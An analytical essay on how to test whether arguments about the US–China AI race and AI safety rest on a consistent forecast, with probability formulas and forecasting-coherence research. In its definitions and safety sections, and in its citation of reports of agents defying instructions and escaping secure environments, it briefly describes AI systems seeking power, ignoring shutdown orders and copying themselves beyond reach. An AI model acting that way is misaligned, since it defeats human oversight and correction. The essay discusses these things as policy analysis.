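# Selective belief in transformative AI: how to test arguments about competition and safety for consistency

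## The pattern and the ideas needed to recognise it

Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence rests on forecasts of how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and whether people will still control them. The same forecasts bear on whether a country must hurry to stay ahead of a rival, in most of the debate the United States ahead of China, and on whether AI development needs limits because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Selective belief is the habit of relying on a claim about AI's future where it helps one's case and rejecting the same claim where it hurts. Accusing someone of this is much easier than proving it, and a well-known essay shows why.

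In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) discusses five risks commonly attributed to AI and rejects four of them. He calls the first, that AI will kill everyone, "a profound category error". AI, he writes, is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". Near the end he adds another risk, which he considers real and probably the scariest of all: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" while the United States and the West do not. He proposes building as fast as possible and driving Western AI to "absolute global dominance, including ultimately inside China itself".

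On one reading, Andreessen changes his estimate of AI between the two passages, likening it to a household appliance when he discusses extinction but saying it will decide whose way of life survives when he discusses China. Alan Jacobs makes roughly this charge in his marginal notes on the essay. He points out that the AI tutors of the opening pages are "infinitely compassionate", while a few pages later AI is only code and wants nothing, and he calls the whole essay a bait-and-switch. In the text from his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Andreessen also writes that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world", which is hard to reconcile with the appliance comparison. And he demands a testable hypothesis from people who fear extinction but offers none for Chinese dominance. He does give evidence of what the Chinese government intends, but that doesn't show it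 could succeed.

But the essay also makes sense if Andreessen holds one consistent view. The toaster remark is about motives and the China passage is about power, and a machine could be enormously powerful without having goals of its own. The danger would then always come from whoever controls the machine. Andreessen accepts that danger earlier in the essay, where he grants that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and on this reading China is the largest case. The channels he names for Chinese influence, such as 5G networks, foreign loans and apps like TikTok, don't require a superhuman machine. His later remarks also fit this reading. In an April interview, summarised in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast. In May, in a conversation with Rogan, *Marc Andreessen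 on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he still described AI as augmenting human thinking more than replacing it.

Andreessen does not define "global AI dominance". If it means that Chinese firms supply most of the world's AI, it is consistent with the picture of AI as a tool. If it means that China could permanently overpower everyone else, AI has to be far stronger, and confidence that people will control it needs a separate argument. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) read it in the stronger sense in *Against racing to AGI*, citing the China passage as an example of the fear that an authoritarian state will dominate the world permanently. In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) challenges a different author, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, on the question of control. Bauschard asks why we should assume the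 United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, alliances and everything else.

Andreessen could reply that control depends on what kind of thing AI is, not on how strong it is. That may well be false. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, points to several recent news reports of AI agents acting against instructions and breaking out of supposedly secure environments. (Hyams sits on the board of a political committee that backs limits on AI, but the incidents are a problem for the view of AI as a tool regardless of who lists them.) Even so, a false belief held consistently is not selective belief. Andreessen's essay alone does not show whether his belief is consistent or selective. The answer has some practical importance because he now advises the US President as a member of a science and technology council,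 according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). Finding it requires a method, which has to start with terms that keep one meaning throughout.

### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would rival those of the industrial revolution. The definition is about effects, so no single system has to be good at everything. A collection of specialised programs that together did most of the world's scientific research would qualify.

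Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. A single AGI could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software to the standard of a competent professional in each field.

Other definitions of AGI set different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems from 0 to 100 percent on tests that psychologists designed for humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require much more, at least the proficiency of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A system could meet the lower standard and not the higher one, so somebody who announces that AGI has arrived and later says it is years away may only have switched definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on competing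 claims about AGI, reports that systems tested in 2025 failed even the lower standard despite their wide knowledge, because it requires parity in every area and the systems were poor at storing long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects more fundamentally that human cognition is not general, and is therefore a bad standard for AGI. We can check a speaker for consistency without resolving this dispute, as long as the speaker means the same thing by AGI both times.

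Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. An example would be a system that completed in a month the medical research that all the world's laboratories would otherwise need a decade to do. (In 2026 the US administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind, which is a separate use of the word.)

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date by which a stated level of AI arrives. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 30 percent by the end of 2030 and 70 percent by 2045. That person can truthfully tell one audience that AGI might be two years off and another that it probably will not come this decade. Both remarks accurately summarise the same timeline, even though they seem to contradict each other. Words like "imminent" and "hype" hide this because they omit the probabilities.

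Lasting dominance is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. A state would have it if, for instance, its AI could find and disable all of a rival's missile submarines before they fired. Researchers call this a "decisive strategic advantage", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take their definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". A market race is a milder competition for customers, chip sales and technical standards. It has no definite end point and does not depend on superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not call it an AGI race because they think a race needs such an end point, and they remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race for the same reason.

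Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. An example would be a system that runs a power grid, ignores orders to shut down and has copied itself to computers nobody can locate. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and its operators then switch it off, it has misbehaved, perhaps alarmingly, but this is not loss of control because the operators were able to correct it.

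### Two arguments that share a forecast

According to the competition argument, very powerful AI may arrive soon, and whichever country builds it first will gain a grave advantage over the others, perhaps lasting dominance. A rival we have good reason to fear is trying to build it first. Proponents conclude that we must move fast and hold the rival back where we can. To capture this view, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

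The safety argument also begins with the premise that very powerful AI may arrive soon. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems do what people intend. A failure could bring loss of control or some other catastrophe, possibly an irreversible one, so development needs limits or checks beforehand. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a current version of this argument in a public post, which Smith (2026) reproduces in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

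So the two arguments have the same opening sentence, more or less. News that AI progress had stalled should weaken both of them, and news that it had sped up should strengthen both. Scott Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*: people who believe in superintelligence think AI is as important as anything can be, and therefore ought to care more than most about who builds it first. (He goes on to argue that safety rules would barely affect the race, which is a claim about the rules and leaves the forecast alone.)

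A person can accept both arguments. In *Import AI 473* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a strategy paper from the research organisation RAND that aims to secure American advantage and also to "ensure humanity's survival with agency" through the arrival of superintelligence. The two aims may conflict. Bauschard sees a similar contradiction in Amodei, who warns in a single essay about a Chinese lead and about AI that escapes human control. Even if the resulting policy is inconsistent, an author who raises both dangers is applying a forecast of powerful AI to both questions, whereas selective belief means withholding it from one of them.

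### Selective belief in both directions

Two invented speakers show the pattern in its plain form.

In March, Senator Hale tells a committee that a rival state could have superintelligence within five years, that whoever builds it first will dominate the century, and that Congress must pay for data centres now. In April, a colleague proposes compulsory safety tests for the most capable AI systems. Hale votes against the bill, saying that superintelligence is science fiction and that Congress should not legislate on it.

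Anna Lindqvist runs a campaign to halt advanced AI. She warns newspapers that superintelligence is probably less than five years away and could kill everyone. An interviewer asks what would happen if her country stopped and its rival carried on. Lindqvist answers that the rival's systems are overhyped chatbots, that the technology is nearing its limits, and that a lead in it would be worth little.

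Each of them could have given a consistent answer. Hale could have said that superintelligence is coming and will stay under control, so the rival is the only serious danger. He would then have had to defend that claim. Lindqvist could have said that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, so a rival's lead would be a disaster for the rival too and no reason to join the race. Both answers keep the forecast fixed and move the disagreement to whether superintelligence can be controlled. Hale and Lindqvist instead show that their belief is selective, because they drop the forecast itself and return to it when the first question comes up again.

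### Disagreement, changes of mind and lies

Clashing quotations can have causes other than selective belief, and the most common is probably disagreement between people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Trump administration is divided on whether AGI is imminent, with several officials and advisers rejecting the idea. Someone who quotes one official warning about AGI and another dismissing it, and then accuses "Washington" of wanting it both ways, has only shown that the two officials disagree. An institution can still have a consistency problem if it adopts policies that rest on incompatible forecasts, but those policies don't show that any one person believes selectively.

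A change of mind happens over time and, at least for a while, goes in one direction. Someone who expected AGI around 2060 when asked in 2021, and around 2030 when asked in 2026, has contradicted their earlier forecast, as people should when new evidence comes in. If they have changed their mind, they should then use the new date when answering questions about both competition and safety. Hale fails this test because his estimate falls between March and April with no news to explain it, and would rise again by the next hearing on data centres.

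Lying is harder to rule out. A liar has a settled private forecast and tells some audience something else. Selective belief requires no deceit. Hale may be sincere in both March and April without ever having compared the two thoughts. Public statements alone are rarely enough to distinguish lying from selective belief, because a liar and a sincere speaker can say the same words. That takes evidence of what the speaker thought in private, such as internal messages. Without it, a critic can fairly say only that the statements are inconsistent, not why.

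### What depends on the forecast

The inconsistency matters because governments base several policies on these forecasts. Controls on the export of advanced chips reduce a country's sales today in order to delay a rival's AI. That is a good trade if the delay comes just before a decisive moment, and a much worse one if no such moment is coming. Transformer argues that if AGI is not the finish line, the case for cutting off China's chips weakens, and winning comes to mean exporting American technology as widely as possible. Public spending on data centres and power plants also depends on the forecasts, because its size can be justified only by some expectation of what the computers will be able to do. Compulsory testing delays products, which is worthwhile if the next system might be dangerous.

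Treaties are perhaps the most sensitive to dates, because they take years to negotiate. If superintelligence is four years away, talks that begin in three years are close to useless. Talk of a race can also damage the negotiations. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the US government published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

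Now suppose a government assumes superintelligence is near when it decides on chips and spending, but far off when it decides on testing and treaties. It spends heavily to build superintelligence first, then has no tests for the system and no agreement with the rival it has alarmed. The opposite mixture is no better. If a government slows its own laboratories because it believes superintelligence is near, but sells its best chips to a rival because it regards AI as an ordinary product, it gives the rival the means to build a system it considers too dangerous to build at home.

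## What each argument assumes, and a test with numbers

Hale's and Lindqvist's inconsistencies were easy to spot because each of them dropped a forecast outright. A speaker who rates one danger as serious and the other as negligible is harder to judge, since a single set of beliefs might support both ratings. To find out whether one does, we can separate the premises that both arguments need from those that only one needs, then put numbers on them and check whether the numbers are consistent.

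### The premises side by side

The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, has four assumptions:

- Building AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains lasting dominance.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who that is.
- Some other actor is already racing or probably will.

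The assumption about dominance has the most reasoning behind it. Proponents argue that AGI would automate most labour, that large groups of AGI systems would speed up economic and technological progress, and that a country far ahead in both could turn its lead into military superiority. Some add that AI systems may increasingly do AI research themselves, with each advance speeding up the next. If so, AGI could come sooner and the leader could pull further ahead.

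The safety argument also has four premises: very powerful AI may arrive soon, controlling it is hard, failure would be catastrophic, and restraint can help. The worry about control is that a system with goals at odds with human values may learn to seek power and resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is an open and hotly disputed question how hard this is to prevent. By "catastrophic" they mean the death of at least 100 million people or something of comparable moral weight. They explain restraint with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level its developers can handle. Tests that show developers are about to cross that level help little if nobody can stop them.

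| Premise | Competition argument | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI may arrive soon | Needs it | Needs it |
| The AI could overpower a major state | Needs it | Needs it if the feared catastrophe is an AI takeover |
| Whoever builds the AI can keep control of it | Needs it | Doubts it |
| It matters greatly which country has the AI | Needs it | Can do without it |
| A rival is racing or soon will be | Needs it | Can do without it |
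| Losing control would be catastrophic | Can do without it | Needs it |
| Restraint can reduce the danger | Can do without it | Needs it |

Both arguments depend on AI arriving soon, and their usual versions also depend on it being extremely powerful. A speaker therefore has to take the same position on those two premises in both debates. Thinking that restraint is useless, or that it hardly matters which country leads, doesn't commit a speaker to any position in the other debate.

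Control is a special case because the two arguments depend on opposite answers to whether a superintelligence will obey its developer. A consistent person can therefore accept one argument and reject the other, as Hale and Lindqvist could have done, but has to use the same answer when judging both. It would be odd to say that the rival's superintelligence will obey the rival and ours will escape, at least without explaining the difference.

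Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the existence of any state that lost control of it. Someone who believes AI would bring lasting dominance can say that loss of control is unlikely, but can't plausibly say that it would be harmless.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that lasting dominance would require a very rapid leap in military capability, since other states could keep pace with gradual gains, and AI that undermines rivals' nuclear deterrents. They think superintelligence is the clearest candidate for meeting both conditions. With AGI, the advantage might go to whichever country spreads it best through its economy, and transformative AI might spread as gradually as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, leaving other states near military parity. The formulas below therefore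 use superintelligence.

### The formulas

Let S be the event that somebody builds superintelligence by the end of 2030. Then

P(rival dominance) = P(S) × P(rival first|S) × P(dominance|rival first, S)

P(loss of control through S) = P(S) × P(loss|S)

The rival can dominate the world through superintelligence only if somebody builds it, the rival is first, and being first brings dominance. People can lose control of superintelligence only if somebody builds it and control fails. Both lines include P(S), the probability that somebody builds superintelligence, which a selective believer raises for one audience and lowers for another.

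The date need not be 2030, but it must be the same in both lines. The formulas leave out other routes to either outcome, such as dominance through a large collection of weaker systems. They also don't apply to someone who wants to win a market race, since that person can set P(S) at zero and still want to sell more chips.

The simplest contradiction involves only P(S). A series of events can't be more probable than any one event in it, so a speaker who gives superintelligence by 2030 a 1 percent chance can't give the rival a 5 percent chance of dominating through it. If Hale means 1 percent when he says "science fiction", he can give the rival at most a 1 percent chance of dominating this way, even if he is certain that the rival would win.

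### Fearing the rival but not the machine

Most speakers never state P(S), and we have to work backwards from what they do state. Suppose a speaker puts rival dominance at 5 percent or more and loss of control below 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the rival has a 25 percent chance of being first if anybody builds superintelligence, and that being first then gives it a 50 percent chance of dominance. (These inputs are for illustration and are not forecasts.)

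The two conditional probabilities multiply to 0.125, so P(S) must be at least 0.05 ÷ 0.125, or 40 percent, for the result to reach 5 percent. The speaker must therefore think superintelligence by 2030 has at least a 40 percent chance. If we use 40 percent for P(S) in the other formula, P(loss|S) must be below 0.001 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25 percent, to keep the probability of loss of control below 0.1 percent.

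So the position is coherent, but it requires the speaker to believe that if superintelligence arrives, the chance of people losing control of it is less than 1 in 400. This covers superintelligence built by anyone, including the rival that the speaker says is in a hurry. The requirement is stricter if the speaker puts the chance of superintelligence above 40 percent. At 80 percent, P(loss|S) has to be below 1 in 800.

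Some people have beliefs that would support a figure this low. Andreessen holds that a machine can no more turn on its owner than a toaster can, and if that is true, the risk may be even lower than 1 in 400. Someone less certain can also get there by multiplying a 5 percent chance that superintelligence would act against its operators by a 4 percent chance that they would then fail to correct it, which gives 0.2 percent. But saying only that engineers will *probably* work it out doesn't justify a figure nearly that low.

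The inputs matter a good deal, as the next table shows for the same two stated estimates.

| Chance the rival is first, given S | Chance it then dominates | P(S) must be at least | Chance of loss, given S, must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 50% | 40% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | 200% | No coherent answer |

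The required forecast ranges from 11 percent to 100 percent, except in the bottom row, where it exceeds 100 percent. A speaker who thinks the rival has a 25 percent chance of being first, and that being first rarely brings dominance, cannot reach 5 percent on any timeline, so that speaker's numbers contradict each other.

The ceiling on P(loss|S) changes much less than one might expect, because P(S) cancels when we divide one formula by the other. The speaker considers rival dominance at least fifty times as likely as loss of control. Both require S, so the same ratio must hold given S. Even if the rival were certain to be first and to dominate, P(loss|S) could be at most 2 percent. This is the fairest figure for a critic to use, because it doesn't require guessing any of the speaker's other beliefs.

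The conditional probabilities also constrain each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring dominance only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that the risk of losing control is theoretically highest when growth is that fast, though they take no position on how high it is overall. In the worked example, the rival gains dominance in one of every eight cases in which somebody builds superintelligence. If they are right, growth is extremely fast in at least those cases. A 2 percent chance of losing control there would contribute 0.25 percent (0.125 × 0.02), which is all the risk the speaker allows, leaving none for American projects or slower ones. They add that a race raises the risk by pushing developers to finish before adequate control measures are ready.

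Confidence in control can also have the opposite effect, because someone who becomes more confident about control should usually become more worried about the rival. P(dominance|rival first, S) already includes the chance that the rival keeps control of its own system, since a government cannot use an AI that has escaped to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some AI risks may be anti-correlated for a similar reason. Learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic might raise the probability that people misuse AI catastrophically. Being confident about control and worried about the rival is therefore not inconsistent in itself.

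### Fearing the machine but not the rival

Another advocate might put the chance of an AI takeover by 2030 at 10 percent and the chance of rival dominance by then at under 0.1 percent. A takeover is the gravest form of loss of control, in which AI systems take power away from humanity. If the takeover comes through superintelligence, P(S) must be at least 10 percent, since the takeover can't be more likely than S. P(dominance|S), short for P(rival first|S) × P(dominance|rival first, S), must then be below 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 1 percent. If the rival has a 25 percent chance of being first, its chance of dominance after getting there first must be less than 4 percent. The speaker in the previous example put that chance at 50 percent.

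Lindqvist could have justified this consistently by saying that loss of control is nearly certain, whoever builds the system. But if S makes a takeover nearly certain, and a takeover has only a 10 percent chance, then she can give S only slightly more than a 10 percent chance. An advocate who says that superintelligence is *probably* coming by 2030, and that the chance of a takeover is 10 percent, must believe that people would usually keep control of it, and we then have to ask who those people would be.

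| P(S) | Chance of takeover, given S | Chance people keep control, given S | Highest chance of rival dominance if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 91% | 9% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% | 0.125% |

In this table I treat takeover and rival dominance as mutually exclusive, which is a simplification because a rival could dominate for a time and lose control later. In the top row, the advocate can allow the rival a 1 in 10 chance of dominance if control holds, which is a fairly loose requirement. In the third row, the advocate can allow only a 1 in 400 chance, which requires as much certainty as the first example required about control.

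An advocate who expects superintelligence soon and does not think takeover is nearly certain therefore needs some other reason to dismiss the rival. One such reason could be that the rival is far behind. If it has less than a 0.2 percent chance of being first, the position works even with P(S) at 50 percent, but the advocate then can't also warn that the two countries are nearly tied.

Alternatively, being first may not bring dominance, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think this. AI may advance in small steps, none of which is decisive against a competitor one step behind. To dominate, a leader might have to be at, say, level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. The rival can try to prevent such a gap by copying or stealing the leader's systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level two or three on a widely used five-level scale of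 cybersecurity, where level five means protection against the best-resourced states. A rival that could not catch up could sabotage or bomb data centres. An army also still needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories may not be able to produce quickly while robotics lags behind.

These are respectable reasons, but an advocate who uses them has to explain how a superintelligence without a state could overpower everybody if a state with superintelligence can't overpower one rival. One possible answer is that threats and air strikes work against a government with a known territory and known data centres, but would do little against software that has copied itself to computers nobody can find. Theft might also make dominance less likely and loss of control more likely, since it gives more people access to dangerous systems. This argument uses the same picture of superintelligence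 throughout, whereas an advocate is inconsistent if they call it irresistible when it escapes but just another product when the rival has it.

Lasting dominance depends on the size of the rival's lead, not on what the rival does with it, so it would not help to say that the rival has peaceful intentions. Such intentions are a reason to fear its dominance less, and belong with the premise about whether it matters who has the AI.

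No single belief has to be extreme, either. With P(S) at 50 percent, a 5 percent chance that the rival is first and a 3 percent chance that it then dominates give 0.15 percent, which is within the limit of 0.2 percent. The first speaker was allowed to multiply probabilities in the same way. Both calculations deserve a little suspicion, because multiplying small factors quickly produces a tiny result, and the person choosing the factors usually knows which result would be convenient.

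Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that numerical models took very different approaches, and that their estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differed by up to nine orders of magnitude. We should not expect people to agree on P(dominance|rival first, S) either. The formulas do not require agreement, because they only check whether one person's numbers are consistent with each other.

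### How common incoherence is

Psychologists have been collecting incoherent sets of numbers for decades, mostly from people with nothing to gain, so incoherence alone does not prove bad faith.

The best-known error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the classic experiment, participants read a description of a woman named Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist, and they consistently thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, from 2026, counts this among the most reliable findings in the psychology of judgment. "China builds superintelligence and uses it to dominate the world" is also a conjunction. It is more vivid than "somebody builds superintelligence", but it has to be less likely.

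Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but tends to seem more likely. Their experiments confirmed the main predictions. People judged a hypothesis more likely when its specific cases were listed, and less likely when the alternative's were. Probabilities for two complementary hypotheses added up to 100 percent, but when there were more than two, the separate estimates added up to more than 100 percent.

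This could produce selective belief without any motive. A speaker at a hearing on China might describe the stolen designs, the new data centres, the disabled submarines and the ultimatum, which makes a rival's dominance seem likely, but mention loss of control only vaguely. A month later, a speaker at a safety conference might describe an AI takeover step by step and mention the rival only vaguely. The probability estimates from the two events could then be inconsistent even though both speakers were honest.

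Experts have this problem too. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel et al., 2018) compared intelligence analysts who used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method for weighing evidence against rival explanations, with analysts who did not. Both groups were prone to unpacking effects, and the method did not improve accuracy. But when the researchers adjusted the analysts' estimates so that each set added up to 100 percent, and then combined the estimates of several analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent.

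*Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics* describes a task that tests whether people's risk estimates are consistent. Participants estimate their chance of experiencing ten events, such as dying in a terrorist attack, within one year and within five. They can score up to 20 points. They score a point each time the one-year figure is no higher than the five-year figure. They also score when a narrow risk, such as death by terrorism, is no higher than a broader one that contains it, such as death from any cause, and when the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. Similar questions would be easy to write for AI. Someone consistent would not rate superintelligence as more likely by 2030 than by 2035, or a rival's dominance through superintelligence as more likely than superintelligence itself.

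### Measuring the gap

There are ways to measure how incoherent a set of estimates is. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, works with a method that looks for the closest coherent set of numbers, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. In the paper's illustration, one judge, Chris, gives one event a 95 percent chance, another event 0 percent, and both together 60 percent. The closest coherent set keeps the 95 percent and changes the other two numbers to 30 percent.

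If a speaker puts superintelligence at 1 percent and rival dominance through superintelligence at 5 percent, the smallest repair by squared distance sets both to 3 percent. Each number moves by only two percentage points, compared with thirty for Chris, even though the speaker's probability of rival dominance was five times the most the forecast allowed. Squared distance is therefore a poor guide when the probabilities are small. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) also looks for the coherent set that differs least from the stated one, but suggests measures such as relative entropy, which is probably better for AI catastrophes because it reacts much more strongly to differences near zero.

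Predd and colleagues tried their repairs on five sets of real forecasts. The panels had 17 to 47 people and included business students, basketball enthusiasts and Houston homeowners. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, of which ten were simple and 24 were combinations such as "this and that" or "this or not that". The researchers knew the outcomes, so they could give each forecaster a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A lower score is better, and somebody who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

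Removing each person's incoherence improved the average score in all five panels, by 9 to 19 percent. The homeowners' average fell from 0.318 to 0.257, and the average for students forecasting stocks fell from 0.309 to 0.273. Both groups would still have done better by answering 50 percent to every question. Combining each panel's forecasts into one coherent set lowered the scores further, to 0.220 and 0.245.

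Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because a theorem ensures that the repairs never worsen the total Brier score, however the events turn out. The scores therefore show that incoherent forecasters can gain accuracy without learning anything new, not that coherent people know more about stocks or houses. The improvement also appeared on a second measure, which compares the average forecast for true events with the average for false ones and which the theorem doesn't cover.

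In 2008 the same four researchers published a fuller version, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, which generalises simple averaging to handle experts who contradict themselves or skip questions. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009), in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, explicitly gave more coherent forecasters more weight. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) reported a larger test, with nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from some 16,000 people. Weighting forecasters by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than the unweighted version. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) summarises several studies of this kind and reports that coherence weighting improved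 on a simple average by more than 30 percent in some cases.

So coherence is some evidence of good judgment, but how much depends on the questions. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reanalysed six experiments from two earlier studies, one with 58 participants and the other with 2,858. In the smaller study, students rated sets of related statements, for instance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Giving more weight to the answers of more coherent people worked for general knowledge and for statistical problems, but a person's coherence on one task did little to predict accuracy on a different one. The weighting also worked less well when the question format made it trivial to be coherent. A politician who answers both AI questions in one interview can easily make the answers consistent, so coherence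 there should count for less than coherence between remarks made months apart.

Mellers and colleagues describe coherence and accuracy as only loosely related in most studies, so a speaker with incoherent numbers could still be right about China or about takeover. But because the numbers are incoherent, at least one has to change before anyone bases a policy on all of them.

### When speakers give only words

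Most public statements about AI use phrases such as "a real danger" or "far-fetched" instead of probabilities. Earlier research found that readers interpret the same probability phrases very differently. Mellers and colleagues built on it by asking forecasters and students to give the best, lowest and highest plausible number for phrases in imagined intelligence reports, such as one saying that China was "likely" to seize a disputed reef by the end of 2014. Interpretations also depend on the event, since people took a "good chance" of cancer to mean a higher probability than a "good chance" of rain. "A serious risk" of Chinese dominance and "a serious risk" of AI takeover may therefore stand for different probabilities even when the same person says both.

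People's probability judgments can be inconsistent even when they use words instead of numbers. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants judged the chances of competing diagnoses on a scale of words, numbers or both. Only one diagnosis could be correct in each case, but the assessments added up to more than 100 percent on every scale, and the excess was larger when the list of diagnoses was longer. When people use only words, an outsider can't locate the error with any confidence.

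One can still run a weaker test by giving each phrase the widest range an ordinary listener would accept and checking whether any numbers in those ranges are consistent. Suppose a speaker says that a rival "could well" dominate the world through superintelligence by 2030, and in another speech calls superintelligence by that date "almost impossible". If "could well" means at least 10 percent and "almost impossible" means at most 5 percent, no numbers in those ranges make the two claims consistent.

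Many apparent contradictions can be resolved in the same way. A speaker might call rival dominance "a serious risk" and loss of control "far-fetched". If these mean at least 1 percent and at most 2 percent respectively, both claims are consistent with a P(S) of 10 percent. With the conditional probabilities from the first worked example, the probability of rival dominance is then 1.25 percent, and P(loss|S) can be as high as 20 percent. The requirement to be 99.75 percent sure of controlling superintelligence follows only from the figures of 5 percent and 0.1 percent, so a critic who applies it to this speaker is relying on numbers the speaker never gave.

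The same goes for the conditional probabilities. A critic who quietly assumes that the rival has a 5 percent chance of being first can make almost anyone who worries about China look incoherent. It is better to ask the speaker and, if the speaker won't answer, to use the inputs that best suit the speaker's case. Votes don't reveal these probabilities either. Hale may have voted against compulsory tests because he puts loss of control at one in a million, or because he puts it at one in ten and thinks these particular tests would be useless.

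## Gathering statements fairly and ruling out other explanations

The checks on a speaker's numbers usually rely on remarks scattered over years of speeches, interviews and hearings. A critic who searches these for a contradiction will nearly always find one. Suppose a senator has made 40 remarks about competition with China and 40 about AI safety, which makes 1,600 possible pairs. If careless wording makes 1 percent of them look contradictory, the critic has 16 pairs to choose from, and readers who see one of them can't tell how many consistent-looking pairs the critic passed over. The best protection is to set the rules for selecting remarks before reading any of them.

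### Building the record

The first step is to fix the speakers and the period. Choosing speakers by office, such as every member of one committee, is safer than starting with someone whose remark caused annoyance. The period should begin and end on dates unrelated to the suspected contradiction, such as the start and end of a session of Congress.

The next step is to collect everything the speaker said about competition and about safety in that period, including routine remarks, because they show what the speaker normally thinks. *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of US congressional committee hearings, lets researchers follow individual members and witnesses. If a search finds nothing on one of the two subjects, researchers should record a gap, because someone who has never mentioned loss of control has not denied that it could happen.

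Each entry needs the date, the forum, the question that prompted the remark and the surrounding text, because a partial quotation can mislead. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, described the machines in it as a rogue AI army and a form of AGI, and went straight on to warn that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). Quoting only half of this passage would make him sound like either a safety campaigner or an advocate of racing, but the whole passage shows that he was worried about both rogue AI and Chinese dominance of AGI.

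Coders then code each remark for the level of AI the speaker means, the date the remark implies and the policy the speaker supports. "Unclear" and "none" are valid codes, and coders should use them often.

The policy needs its own column because people draw opposite conclusions from the same claim. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes Republicans citing the race with China to argue for lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the same race to argue for tighter limits on chip sales.

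Coders can easily misread the word "race." An essay in Lawfare points out that most readers take it to imply a finish line. But if a speaker never says what the winner gets, a coder can't tell what level of AI the speaker has in mind. A speaker can also doubt the race without doubting the technology. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects only the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. A coder who filed it under "thinks AI is hype" would create a false contradiction.

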